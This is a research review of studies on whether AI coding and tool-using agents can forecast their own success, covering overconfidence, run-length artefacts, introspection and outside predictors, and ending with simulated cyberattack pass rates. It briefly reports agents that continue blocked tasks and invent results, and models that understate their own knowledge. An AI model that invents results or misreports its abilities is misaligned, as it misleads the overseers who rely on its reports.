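*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* tested three models on 100 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines across about four files. The forecasts came from a separate copy of the model, not from the agent doing the work. This copy could read the program's files but not change them, and it saw different information at each stage:

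- **Before the run:** It saw the task description and the original program.
- **During the run:** It saw the agent's record so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- **After the run:** It saw the finished patch and estimated whether the patch was correct.
- **After a search for bugs:** It saw the same patch, but had to look for faults before giving a number.

Using a separate copy of the agent as the forecaster probably matters little before a run, because the working agent hasn't done anything yet. It matters more after the run, because the forecaster sees the patch but not the errors the agent met while writing it.

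| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| **Average forecast** | | | |
| Before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| At 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **AUROC (95% interval)** | | | |
| Before the run | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| At 75% of the steps | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
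| After the run | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| After a search for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The intervals are wide because each model passed only 22 to 35 tasks, and most of the intervals include 0.5, the score expected from chance. Seeing the patch after the run didn't help the models rank the tasks. All three did slightly better before the run, though the differences could be chance. On one task in the qutebrowser web browser, the forecaster first estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. After seeing a plausible patch, the forecaster raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

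Asking agents to look for bugs in their work lowered their forecasts, but did not always help to separate passes from failures. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by 11 points on passes and 12 on failures, so the ranking got no better. Rescaling the ordinary forecasts to fit past results would have corrected their overall level far more accurately. Claude's forecasts fell by 8 points on passes and 16 on failures, which suggests that it found some real faults, although the difference could also be chance. A user who gets a low forecast after asking an agent to criticise its work should therefore compare it with the forecasts that the same question usually produces.

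### Passes after low forecasts

Across all the models and methods in the study, only 11% of forecasts were below 30% on tasks the agent passed, while 62% were 70% or higher on tasks it failed. The clock-change agent's forecast of 10% would have been unusual for a task it went on to pass.

The 11% is the share of passes that had a forecast below 30%, not the chance of a pass after such a forecast. Calculating that chance also requires the share of failures that had a low forecast, which is at most 38% because 62% of failures had a high one. The three models passed 28% of their tasks on average. If each model contributed equally to the forecasts, the agents must have passed at least about 10% of the time after a low forecast. They passed about 28% of the time if low forecasts were equally common on failures and passes.

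An agent that is overconfident on average can still underestimate its chances when its forecast is low. If its forecasts contain no information, the base rate is a better guide, and cutting a 10% forecast to 5% to correct for overconfidence makes it less accurate.

A low forecast carries some information if the agent is even slightly better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely it is to pass them. As a rough guide, suppose Claude's forecasts before a run follow two bell curves of equal width, one for passes and one for failures, far enough apart to give its AUROC of 0.64. If Claude gave a forecast lower than 90% of those it gives on failures, its chance of passing would fall from 27% to about 15%. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, a pass after that forecast would raise the probability of competence to about 70%, compared with 86% for a user who ignored the forecast.

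Even this modest effect is uncertain. At the lower end of the interval for Claude's AUROC, the chance of a pass after the same low forecast would be about 28%, so the forecast would be useless. At the upper end, the chance would be about 5%, so a pass would be surprising.

### Doubt that grows during a run

The study's best evidence about low forecasts comes from Claude Opus 4.5. The forecasts for its runs averaged 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% halfway and 17% at three-quarters. The last average was ten points below its pass rate and was the only one in the study that was too low.

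This growing doubt hardly distinguished runs that passed from runs that failed. Claude's AUROC fell from 0.62 at the first checkpoint to 0.52 at the last two. If anything, its doubt grew more when it was succeeding, since its forecasts dropped by an average of 46 points in runs that passed and 38 in runs that failed. That difference is weak evidence, because the other two models showed no significant pattern. With 27 passes and 73 failures, a rough 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.52 runs from 0.39 to 0.65, so the later forecasts may still have had some predictive value.

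Taken at face value, these results mean that a success after such doubt is about as surprising as any other success by the same agent on these tasks. The 27% base rate is therefore a better starting point than the 17% forecast. The success may still have been lucky, because the base rate alone doesn't show how likely a success is to recur.

Other models have grown more confident as they worked. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested five OpenAI and five Claude models on 499 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. After every tool call, the agent estimated its probability of success. All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

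The Sonnet models got better at ranking tasks by likelihood of success during the first few steps, then became worse at it than they were at the start. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would pass, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, which later narrowed the gap. Four of the ten models ranked their results significantly better after submitting an answer than after the first tool call. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

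It isn't clear why Claude Opus 4.5 lost confidence in one study and the Sonnet models gained it in the other. The studies used different models, tasks and questions. The separate copy of Opus had instructions to look for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt, whereas the Sonnet models judged work they were still doing. If the wording matters that much, a user needs past forecasts made under the same instructions to interpret a mid-run forecast of 17%.

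### Learning from failures

An overconfident agent might correct itself if it could see its own failures. Barkan and colleagues tested this with short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. In a first test without feedback, every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking tasks by their likelihood of success. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and ranked tasks better, but the GPT and Llama models didn't show this trend.

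The researchers then offered each model a series of nine work contracts. For each one, the model forecast its chance of success and chose whether to accept. It earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure, and it could still see earlier contracts and their results. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract.

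Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose, but its forecasts fell only slightly and its AUROC didn't improve. It made money mainly by becoming more cautious, which helped because its forecasts had been somewhat informative from the start. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices and made almost no profit. Every model still forecast a success rate above 50% at the end, even though it had seen itself fail about half the time.

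The models' choices were close to those a risk-averse person would make if they believed the models' forecasts. The stated forecasts therefore predicted what the models did, but they were too high as estimates of the models' chances of success.

A forecast that falls after several failures may thus reflect the agent's recent record more than the current task. If the clock-change agent had just failed to fix five other bugs, it might have forecast 10% for any sixth bug. The user could check by asking for forecasts on a few other tasks in the same session. If those are also 10%, the original forecast contains little information about the clock-change bug.

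Showing an agent its past mistakes may not be enough to correct its forecasts. In *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), an agent wrote and revised algorithms for finding recurring patterns in DNA, and had to predict a range for the score before each test. Across five versions of the experiment, the score fell within that range 32% to 61% of the time, and in four versions most misses were below the range. The forecasts never improved over a run, although the agent had a history of its predictions and results. The study was done by one independent researcher using one model, GLM-4.7, and it tested forecasts of scores, which differ from forecasts of passing.

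### How run length imitates foresight

Forecasts made during a run can appear to predict failure just because failed runs tend to be longer. Many agents stop when they reach the goal but otherwise continue until they run out of steps. A score that falls with every step will then be lower for failures, even if it is unrelated to how well the work is going.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The agents stated their confidence at each step, and one method scored a whole run by multiplying these numbers together. Each number below 1 lowers the product, so long runs get low scores. Matsnev also tested two scores that ignored the agent's stated confidence. One replaced the stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1, and the other was 1 divided by the number of steps in the run.

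The test covered ALFWorld (a simulated household described in text), WebShop (a simulated online shop), and REAL (a set of copies of real websites). These results are for GPT-5.1 with the simplest of three prompts.

| AUROC | ALFWorld | WebShop | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidences, multiplied | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Random numbers, multiplied | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 1 divided by the number of steps | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

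On ALFWorld, the agent's stated confidence predicted success no better than random numbers did, though both scored well. On WebShop, it slightly improved predictions based on run length, and on REAL it was no better than chance. Stated confidence did better on REAL with a different prompt, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for run length, though from only 100 runs.

The published formula takes a geometric mean, which would remove most of the effect of length. Random numbers could hardly reach 0.92 that way, so the reported scores probably come from a plain product. An evaluator can reduce the effect of length by averaging the confidences or, better, by comparing forecasts made at the same early step.

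Run length can't affect a forecast made before the first step, such as the clock-change agent's 10%. But anyone who judges that agent's forecasts from records of longer runs should check whether the number of steps alone would have predicted the results equally well.

### Hard tasks and bad attempts

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, removes the effects of both length and task difficulty. The study trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state after each action the chance that the whole run would succeed. If c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the reward for the forecast was

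1 − (c − Y)²

An agent gets the highest average score by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, stating 20% scores 0.84 on average, while stating 50% scores 0.75 and stating 0% scores 0.80. Some versions of the training added further terms, for example to stop the agent from giving only extreme answers.

In tests on recorded runs, training raised the AUROC of the agent's forecasts from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85, depending on the environment. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86. After a correction for both, the trained forecasts still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, so the agent had learned something beyond step number and output length.

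The length effect was strong in the live tests on ALFWorld. The agent passed about 20% of its runs, but only 5.7% of all steps belonged to a passing run, which implies that failed runs were about four times as long. Hathidara therefore also examined the first three steps alone, before a run's length could help predict its outcome. AUROC on those steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 under four versions of the reward. Calibration improved much more, mostly because the agent learned that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

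Because the agent attempted each task several times, Hathidara could also compare successful and failed attempts at the same task. On the 15 to 20 tasks that had both, the AUROC in the early steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it. No version of the training met the goal Hathidara had set in advance for this comparison. The agent had become better at recognising hard tasks from the first step, but not at predicting which attempts at a given task would succeed.

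In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, training helped the agent distinguish attempts at the same task. The improvement was largest on the first step and disappeared over the full run. These are small experiments with an old model, so stronger agents may behave differently.

An agent may forecast a low chance of success because the task is hard or because its current attempt is going badly, and the reason affects how likely it is to pass again. Suppose the clock-change agent correctly forecasts a 10% chance of success before it starts, because the bug is hard. If it passes, it was lucky and will probably fail next time. Now suppose it would fix the bug in 70% of runs, but in this run it has opened the wrong file, a mistake it recovers from only 10% of the time. A forecast of 10% at that point is also correct, and a pass would also be lucky, but a new run would start without the mistake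 and have a 70% chance of passing.

A user should therefore note when the agent gave its forecast. An accurate low forecast made before the run is evidence that the agent won't pass again, but one made halfway through may show only that the agent recovered from a bad start.

### Doubts about the task itself

An agent may also give a low forecast because it suspects the task is impossible as written. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, studied such doubts in GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026. They changed tasks from Terminal-Bench and τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, so that the agent couldn't properly complete them. In one task, the agent had to recover eleven records when only five ever existed.

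In a separate test, the agent estimated the probability that each task was feasible. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.89 on new Terminal-Bench tasks and 0.63 on new shop tasks, before the researchers adjusted the harness. The Terminal-Bench figure is far better than those for the success forecasts above, but judging whether a task is feasible is different from predicting success. An agent can see that a file is missing without knowing how well it would do if the file were there.

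In one test, an agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked Terminal-Bench tasks, but it stopped and gave the correct reason without inventing a result in only 26. An agent that doubts it can complete a task may therefore continue anyway.

If such an agent then passes, the reason for its doubt matters more than the number, so a user who asks for a forecast should also ask for the reason. Suppose the clock-change agent gave 10% because the project lacked the rules for when clocks change. If it was right and had no other source for the rules, it couldn't have done the intended work, so the pass was probably unearned, and it might pass the same way every time. If the rules were in another folder, the agent was wrong about the task, and its forecast doesn't show whether it could repair the bug.

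### The missing experiment

None of these studies reports rerunning the tasks that an agent passed after a low forecast, which would be the most direct test of whether such passes are lucky. Hathidara's comparison of several attempts at each task comes closest, but it measures how well confidence ranks attempts, not how often low-confidence successes recur. The studies also test no model newer than GPT-5.5. The Princeton study of reliability found better calibration in recent models, up to May 2026, but it asked for confidence only after the run.

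An evaluator could run the experiment in four steps:

1. Ask the agent for a forecast on each task in a separate session, then run it once on every task.
2. Sort the passes into those that followed low forecasts and those that followed high ones.
3. Run the agent ten more times on each passed task, restoring the starting conditions each time.
4. Compare how often the passes in the two groups recur, leaving out the original run.

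If an agent is less likely to repeat a pass when its forecast was low than when it was high, the forecasts help identify lucky passes. A user can ignore the forecast when judging a pass if there is no such difference. Asking for forecasts in a separate session is a precaution, because asking during the work may interfere with it. In Matsnev's study, the average success rate across five models fell from 28.6% with the simplest request for confidence to 27.0% with the most elaborate. The fall is small and could partly be due to chance.

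The main difficulty is finding enough passes that followed low forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 27% of tasks, and 11% of those passes had forecasts below 30%. At those rates, an evaluator would need about 1,700 tasks to collect 50 passes after low forecasts. With 50 passes in each group, the experiment could probably detect a 20-percentage-point difference in how often passes recur, but not a 10-point difference. Defining "low" as the lowest fifth of the agent's own forecasts would reduce the number of tasks to about 900, if the agent passed the tasks in that fifth at its usual rate.

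Evaluators may be able to start without new agent runs. A forecast that uses only information available before a run can be collected after it. Bjarnason and colleagues already have ten runs by each of their agents on each of 500 bugs, and the models are open-weight, so anyone with the same versions could ask them for forecasts now. For every pass, the same agent's other nine runs on that bug show how often it recurred. However, the bugs come from a well-known public benchmark, and a model may have seen some of the fixes in training. If so, both its forecasts and its results may differ from those on new bugs.

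Forecasts made during a run need an extra comparison. The evaluator would have to save the state of the run at the moment of the forecast, then start some runs from that state and others from the beginning. In the wrong-file example, runs from the saved state would pass 10% of the time and runs from the beginning 70%. The agent's doubt would therefore have been justified, even though it would probably pass again if it started the task over.

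## Whether a model knows more about itself than an observer does

The clock-change agent may have based its 10% forecast on something only it could detect, such as a failure to recall the rule for when clocks change. Or it may have relied on the bug report, which looks difficult to anyone who reads it. In the first case the agent has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer with the same outside evidence lacks.

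An evaluator can test whether an agent knows more about itself than an observer does by asking a second model to forecast the agent's results from the same information, including any record of its past results. If the agent's own forecasts are more accurate over many tasks, it probably has some privileged access to itself. If the second model's forecasts are at least as accurate, the agent's may still be useful, but the test gives no evidence that they draw on anything an observer lacks.

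In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define introspection as a process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then correctly report a fever, but anyone else in the room could read the same thermometer, so the report isn't introspection. The limit on computation matters for agents because an observer could otherwise run the agent a hundred times and count the passes, which would predict success better than almost any forecast the agent made about itself.

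### Difficulty that anyone can see

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict whether a coding agent will pass a task without looking inside its model. They use published results to give each model and each harness an ability score and each task a difficulty score. The predicted chance of success is

σ(model ability + harness ability − task difficulty)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If the model scores 1.0, the harness 0.5 and the clock-change bug 3.7, the total is −2.2 and the predicted chance is 10%.

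For a task that no agent has tried, the observer estimates the difficulty from the bug report, the program, the tests and a reference solution. On all four coding benchmarks studied, this method ranked results significantly better than each agent's average pass rate did. The observer has an advantage over most agents, which don't see the reference solution or the hidden tests.

A self-forecast based only on visible difficulty is still evidence. If the agent passes one in ten tasks that look like this one, a pass is surprising no matter who made the forecast. But the same evidence shouldn't be counted twice. Suppose the agent's base rate of success is 27%, and both the agent and a second model give calibrated forecasts of 10% after reading the same bug report. Treating the two forecasts as independent would lower the estimate to about 3%. If both are based on the same visible difficulty, the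 estimate should stay at 10%.

### Predicting one's own short answers

The cross-prediction test comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models to predict features of the answers they would give in hypothetical situations. For example, a model had to name the second letter of the answer it would give if asked to complete a sentence beginning "Near the summits of Mount". Models also had to predict whether an answer would be an odd or even number, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking option. They had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

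Before any special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then predicted the first model's answers on sets of prompts left out of the training.

| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy when it predicted itself | Accuracy when the other model predicted it |
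|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in capability can't explain the result. More training examples didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. A model that had only memorised a description of itself should have kept predicting the old answers.

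The result closest to a forecast of success is about how well a model predicts the probabilities of its own answers. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should give a 70% chance that the second letter will be "a". On questions like this, Llama's predicted probabilities missed the true ones by an average of 23 percentage points before training and 8.7 after, while the model trained to predict Llama missed by 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so Llama couldn't have copied the percentages from them. Llama improved less on other kinds of question.

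The advantage disappeared on some tasks that look more like an agent's work. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of their reply, the main character's name in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally working out its next word and then finding the relevant property of that word. If so, it could predict "Fuji" and find the "u", but it couldn't work through a whole story this way. An agent's run is even harder to predict, because it can take dozens of steps and depends on files the agent hasn't opened yet.

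Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change an answer under pressure, for example after a user asked "Are you sure?". It predicted this with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy. Both were well above the 50% baseline, so the forecasts were useful even though they showed no sign of privileged access.

Later tests have given conflicting results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how each of them would behave. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than explanations from other model families did, even when the other models were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from a model seeing its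 own written reasoning, which an observer could also read if given it. However, the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason at length before answering, had an advantage too.

### Temperature and the similarity objection

Song and colleagues tested whether models can detect their own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words. Two OpenAI models and two Google models wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after writing a deliberately crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting.

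The researchers then gave the sentences and the original instructions to all four models. The model that had written a sentence was no better than the others at judging the temperature used, and none did better than chance. This is good evidence that these models couldn't detect their temperature, but weaker evidence about other kinds of self-knowledge, partly because software usually applies the temperature after the model has calculated its probabilities. A model could still, in principle, notice that it had just produced words it considered improbable, but these models showed no sign of doing so.

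Van Duijn and colleagues describe another experiment by Song and colleagues, in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Song and colleagues compared these judgments with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences, which a model does calculate. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

The temperature result leaves open why Binder and colleagues found an advantage. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) discusses an argument by Song and colleagues that such advantages reflect similarity between models. If models predict a target model's answers by working out what they would answer themselves, the best predictor will be the model most like the target, which is the target itself. The target could then outperform other models on the cross-prediction test without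 examining its internal states.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives some support to both sides. After training, models explained their own internal computations more accurately than other models could explain them, even when the other models were more capable. But an explainer's accuracy also rose with its similarity to the model it was explaining.

The dispute affects who a user should ask for a forecast. If similarity explains the advantage, a fresh copy of the agent's model should forecast about as well as the agent. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* used such copies, and in that case its poor results may not be due to the choice of forecaster. But if the working agent has information that a fresh copy lacks, such as a trace of doubt from an earlier step, the paper's forecasts may have missed it.

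### Detecting an inserted concept

Lindsey tested self-knowledge more directly by changing a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. He recorded the pattern of activations associated with a word such as "dust" or "poetry". He then asked the model whether it detected an inserted thought, and added the pattern while the model processed the question and replied.

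Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best strength and location for the insertion. A trial counted as a success only if the model identified the concept correctly and reported the insertion before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own reply. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to detect anything. The insertions also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general tendency to agree.

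These results show that an internal state can affect a model's report about itself, but only under favourable conditions. The instructions had told the model that someone might insert a thought. When Lindsey instead asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only two of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the insertion. In one failed trial, where the inserted concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting an inserted thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

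Even perfect detection of inserted concepts wouldn't give a model access to its probability of success. An inserted concept is present in the model's activations when it answers, but the probability of success also depends on the program and the tests.

### Judging whether an answer is right

Binder and colleagues point out that predicting whether an answer will be correct is different from predicting the answer, because correctness depends on facts outside the model. They cite a test by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), which had mixed but generally positive results for self-prediction in models about as capable as GPT-3.

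Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that larger models had no advantage over an observer in predicting their own correctness. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging whether Llama's answers were correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 78.3%. Qwen's greater knowledge could make it the better judge even if Llama had some private information about itself.

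The researchers therefore hid the answers and asked each model to predict from the questions alone whether Llama would be correct. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. Llama's accuracy on MMLU is about 78%, so a predictor that said "correct" every time would have scored about as well. By this measure, neither model could do much to identify Llama's errors in advance, so the comparison is a weak test of which model knew more about Llama.

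A record of past results helped more. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the results of eight models and compared it with versions trained on the results of only one. With equal amounts of training, the general predictor had an AUROC of 0.89 for Llama3.1-8B's answers and 0.87 for Gemma3-27B's, compared with 0.86 and 0.81 for the specialised versions. Its AUROC on MMLU also exceeded that of Llama3-70B's own untrained confidence by 0.265. That comparison doesn't test privileged access, because the two had different information. But a user who wants a good forecast may do better to train an observer on past results than to ask the model.

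### Questions on which models disagree

An observer can also do well because models tend to get the same questions right. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that this agreement can hide a model's privileged knowledge of itself. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions. If the observer is one of them and knows perfectly which questions it will answer correctly, it could predict the other's results on those 80 by forecasting its own, even if it knew nothing about the other model.

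To remove this advantage, they examined the questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. Using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a model would answer correctly. The probes used the activations produced while a model read the question, not the model's own forecasts. One probe used the activations of the model whose answers it predicted, and others used those of a different model.

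| | Factual questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where two models were both right or both wrong | About 80% | About 75% |
| Advantage of a model's own activations, all questions | None for two of the three models | None |
| Advantage of a model's own activations, disagreements only | About 5%, in all nine combinations of model and dataset | None |

The advantage on factual questions appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones. Ashuach and colleagues think this fits with models retrieving facts from memory, since each model remembers different facts. For mathematics, another model's activations were about as informative as the model's own at every depth.

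Looking only at disagreements puts the observer at a disadvantage, because any signal about its own success is misleading on every one of those questions. This may account for part of the 5% gap. However, the same selection produced no gap in mathematics, so it doesn't always create one.

A coding task combines both kinds of work. The clock-change agent has to remember how a date library behaves, which resembles answering a factual question, and then trace a fault through several files, which is probably closer to mathematics. Based on these results, its activations might contain some private evidence about the recall but little about the tracing. This extrapolates from short questions to a much longer task.

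### Observers that read run records

Outside predictors of an agent's success can use the record of its run as well as the task description. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained predictors on more than 21,000 run records to save money by ending runs whose results were already clear. The predictors used counts of actions such as edits, searches and repeated errors, along with the text of the task and the tool outputs. They made a prediction only when their confidence passed a threshold, and otherwise the run continued.

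The researchers tested each agent with predictors trained only on other agents. They chose the thresholds to keep the errors in agents' overall pass rates to about two percentage points or less.

| Test | Threshold | Success predictions that were right | Failure predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, new model | 95% | 93.9% (covering 20.4% of runs) | 96.7% (14.4%) |
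| Terminal-Bench, new model | 90% | 82.7% (1.6%) | 89.4% (19.3%) |
| Terminal-Bench, new harness | 85% | 69.0% (6.2%) | 91.8% (11.2%) |
| Toolathlon (tool use), new model | 90% | No predictions | 96.6% (27.6%) |

Outside SWE-bench Verified, failure predictions remained reliable, but success predictions were much less so. At the same 85% threshold on Terminal-Bench, success predictions were right 81.8% of the time with a new model but only 69.0% with a new harness. Shi and colleagues explain that the predictors rely on the rhythm of a run, such as how often the agent tests its work, and that the harness determines this rhythm.

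These observers had information that a user with a new bug wouldn't have. They had learned from other agents' runs on the same tasks, so they could recognise tasks that most agents fail. On SWE-bench Verified, they also compared the agent's work with a reference solution, but removing that comparison lowered their overall accuracy only from 95.0% to 93.9%.

An average over many agents can also hide large errors for one of them. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (YanZe Cao, 2026) applied a version of the same predictor, without the reference solutions, to ten models' runs on SWE-bench Verified. Across all the models, the predictor's confidence in success was only about two percentage points too high. But it marked 235 runs by GPT-5 mini as successes with an average confidence of about 97%, and only 78% of them passed. For Claude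 Opus 4.6, the predictor's confidence in failure was about 11 percentage points too high.

Both errors persisted when Cao changed the training agents, the tasks and the threshold. They didn't clearly recur on Terminal-Bench, where the predictor's confidence was never high enough to forecast a success for GPT-5 mini. A user who relies on an outside predictor therefore needs to check its accuracy on the particular agent, just as they would check the agent's own forecasts.

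In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) address the harder problem of telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. Their predictor, Precog-RM, compares a run's actions and tool outputs with four passing and four failing runs of the same task by the same model. On models whose runs were not in its training data, its AUROC averaged 0.795 after training on one other model's runs and 0.835 after training on two. In these tests, the agent's written reasoning added no useful signal beyond its actions and tool outputs.

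These figures can't fairly be compared with the weaker 0.59 to 0.66 that Hathidara found for an agent's forecasts on attempts at the same task, because Hathidara's cover only the first three steps and that agent had no examples of passing and failing runs. Precog-RM can't help a user judge a surprising first pass, because it needs several runs of the task with known results, and a user who has those could count how many passed.

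### From private information to a useful forecast

None of these cross-prediction tests compares an agent's forecasts with an observer's on long tasks, so it is still unclear whether the clock-change agent had privileged access. An evaluator who runs that comparison should also check whether the agent's forecasts add anything to the observer's, since the agent may have a little private information even if the observer forecasts better overall. Suppose the observer gives each of 100 tasks a 30% chance of success, while the agent gives half of them 10% and the other half 50%. If the agent passes five tasks in the first half and 25 in the second, its forecasts contain information that the observer missed. If it passes 15 in each half, its forecasts add nothing.

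A negative result would apply only to the agent's stated forecasts, and its activations might still contain more information. In all three environments of Hathidara's study, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its next words predicted success better than its stated confidence did before training. An observer couldn't have calculated that measure from the run record alone, and the model made poor use of the underlying information in its stated forecasts. Such signals may also come too late to help. *Last Step Matters* (2026) examined several measures of uncertainty in long research tasks and found that they separated good runs from bad ones only near the end.

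Training affects how much of this information the stated number reflects. After Hathidara's training, the agent's stated confidence became a better predictor than its uncertainty about its next words, which had become less predictive. Lindsey found that models without the final stages of training couldn't reliably detect inserted concepts. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in such tests, and versions trained to refuse less did better. A low forecast may therefore reflect trained caution. Lindsey also notes that models sometimes claim to lack knowledge that they have, so an agent may give itself a 10% chance of fixing a bug that it can usually fix.

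An agent with real access to its own state can still forecast badly. Suppose the clock-change agent correctly detects that it can't recall the rule for when clocks change, so it forecasts a 10% chance of fixing the bug. It then finds the rule in the project's documentation, as it would in eight runs out of ten, and fixes the bug. Its forecast was far too low, even though it was right about its memory, which an observer couldn't have checked from the bug report. An observer who knew nothing about the agent's memory but had noticed the documentation would have made a better forecast.

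## Rare successes in capability tests

An agent that fixes the clock-change bug in three runs out of ten has about a 97% chance of passing at least once in ten runs, but only about a six-in-a-million chance of passing all ten. The chance of passing every run matters to a user who leaves the agent unsupervised. But a mathematician with an open conjecture needs only one correct proof, and someone assessing whether a model could break into a network may have to worry about one success in many runs.

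Suppose a success is worth G, an attempt costs c and a failure does further harm L. If the success probability is p, an attempt is worthwhile on average when

pG > c + (1 − p)L

If the harm from a bad repair is nine times the value of a good one, the agent has to succeed more than 90% of the time to be worth using, even if its attempts are free. If a checker catches every failure, L is zero, and a 3% chance of success is enough as long as a success is worth more than about 33 times the cost of an attempt. The user therefore needs to know whether an early pass was lucky, while the mathematician can accept a proof that was found by luck.

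### Ten runs of a simulated attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated company networks. One simulation has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had finished it in 6 of 10 runs.

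The exact 95% interval for the earlier version's success rate is about 7% to 65%, the same as for the coding agent's three passes in ten. For the newer version, it is 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally good, nine successes in 20 runs would still split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 runs of each version.

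Other evidence suggests that the newer version really is stronger. It finished a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 runs. The research organisation Epoch AI considers the earlier version very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the newer one much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting software flaws.

Someone assessing the danger may not need to determine which version is better. The table shows what each end of the two intervals would imply for ten independent runs.

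| Success probability per run | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (low end, earlier version) | 52% | Almost 0% |
| 26% (low end, newer version) | 95% | Almost 0% |
| 65% (high end, earlier version) | Over 99.9% | 1% |
| 88% (high end, newer version) | Over 99.9% | 28% |

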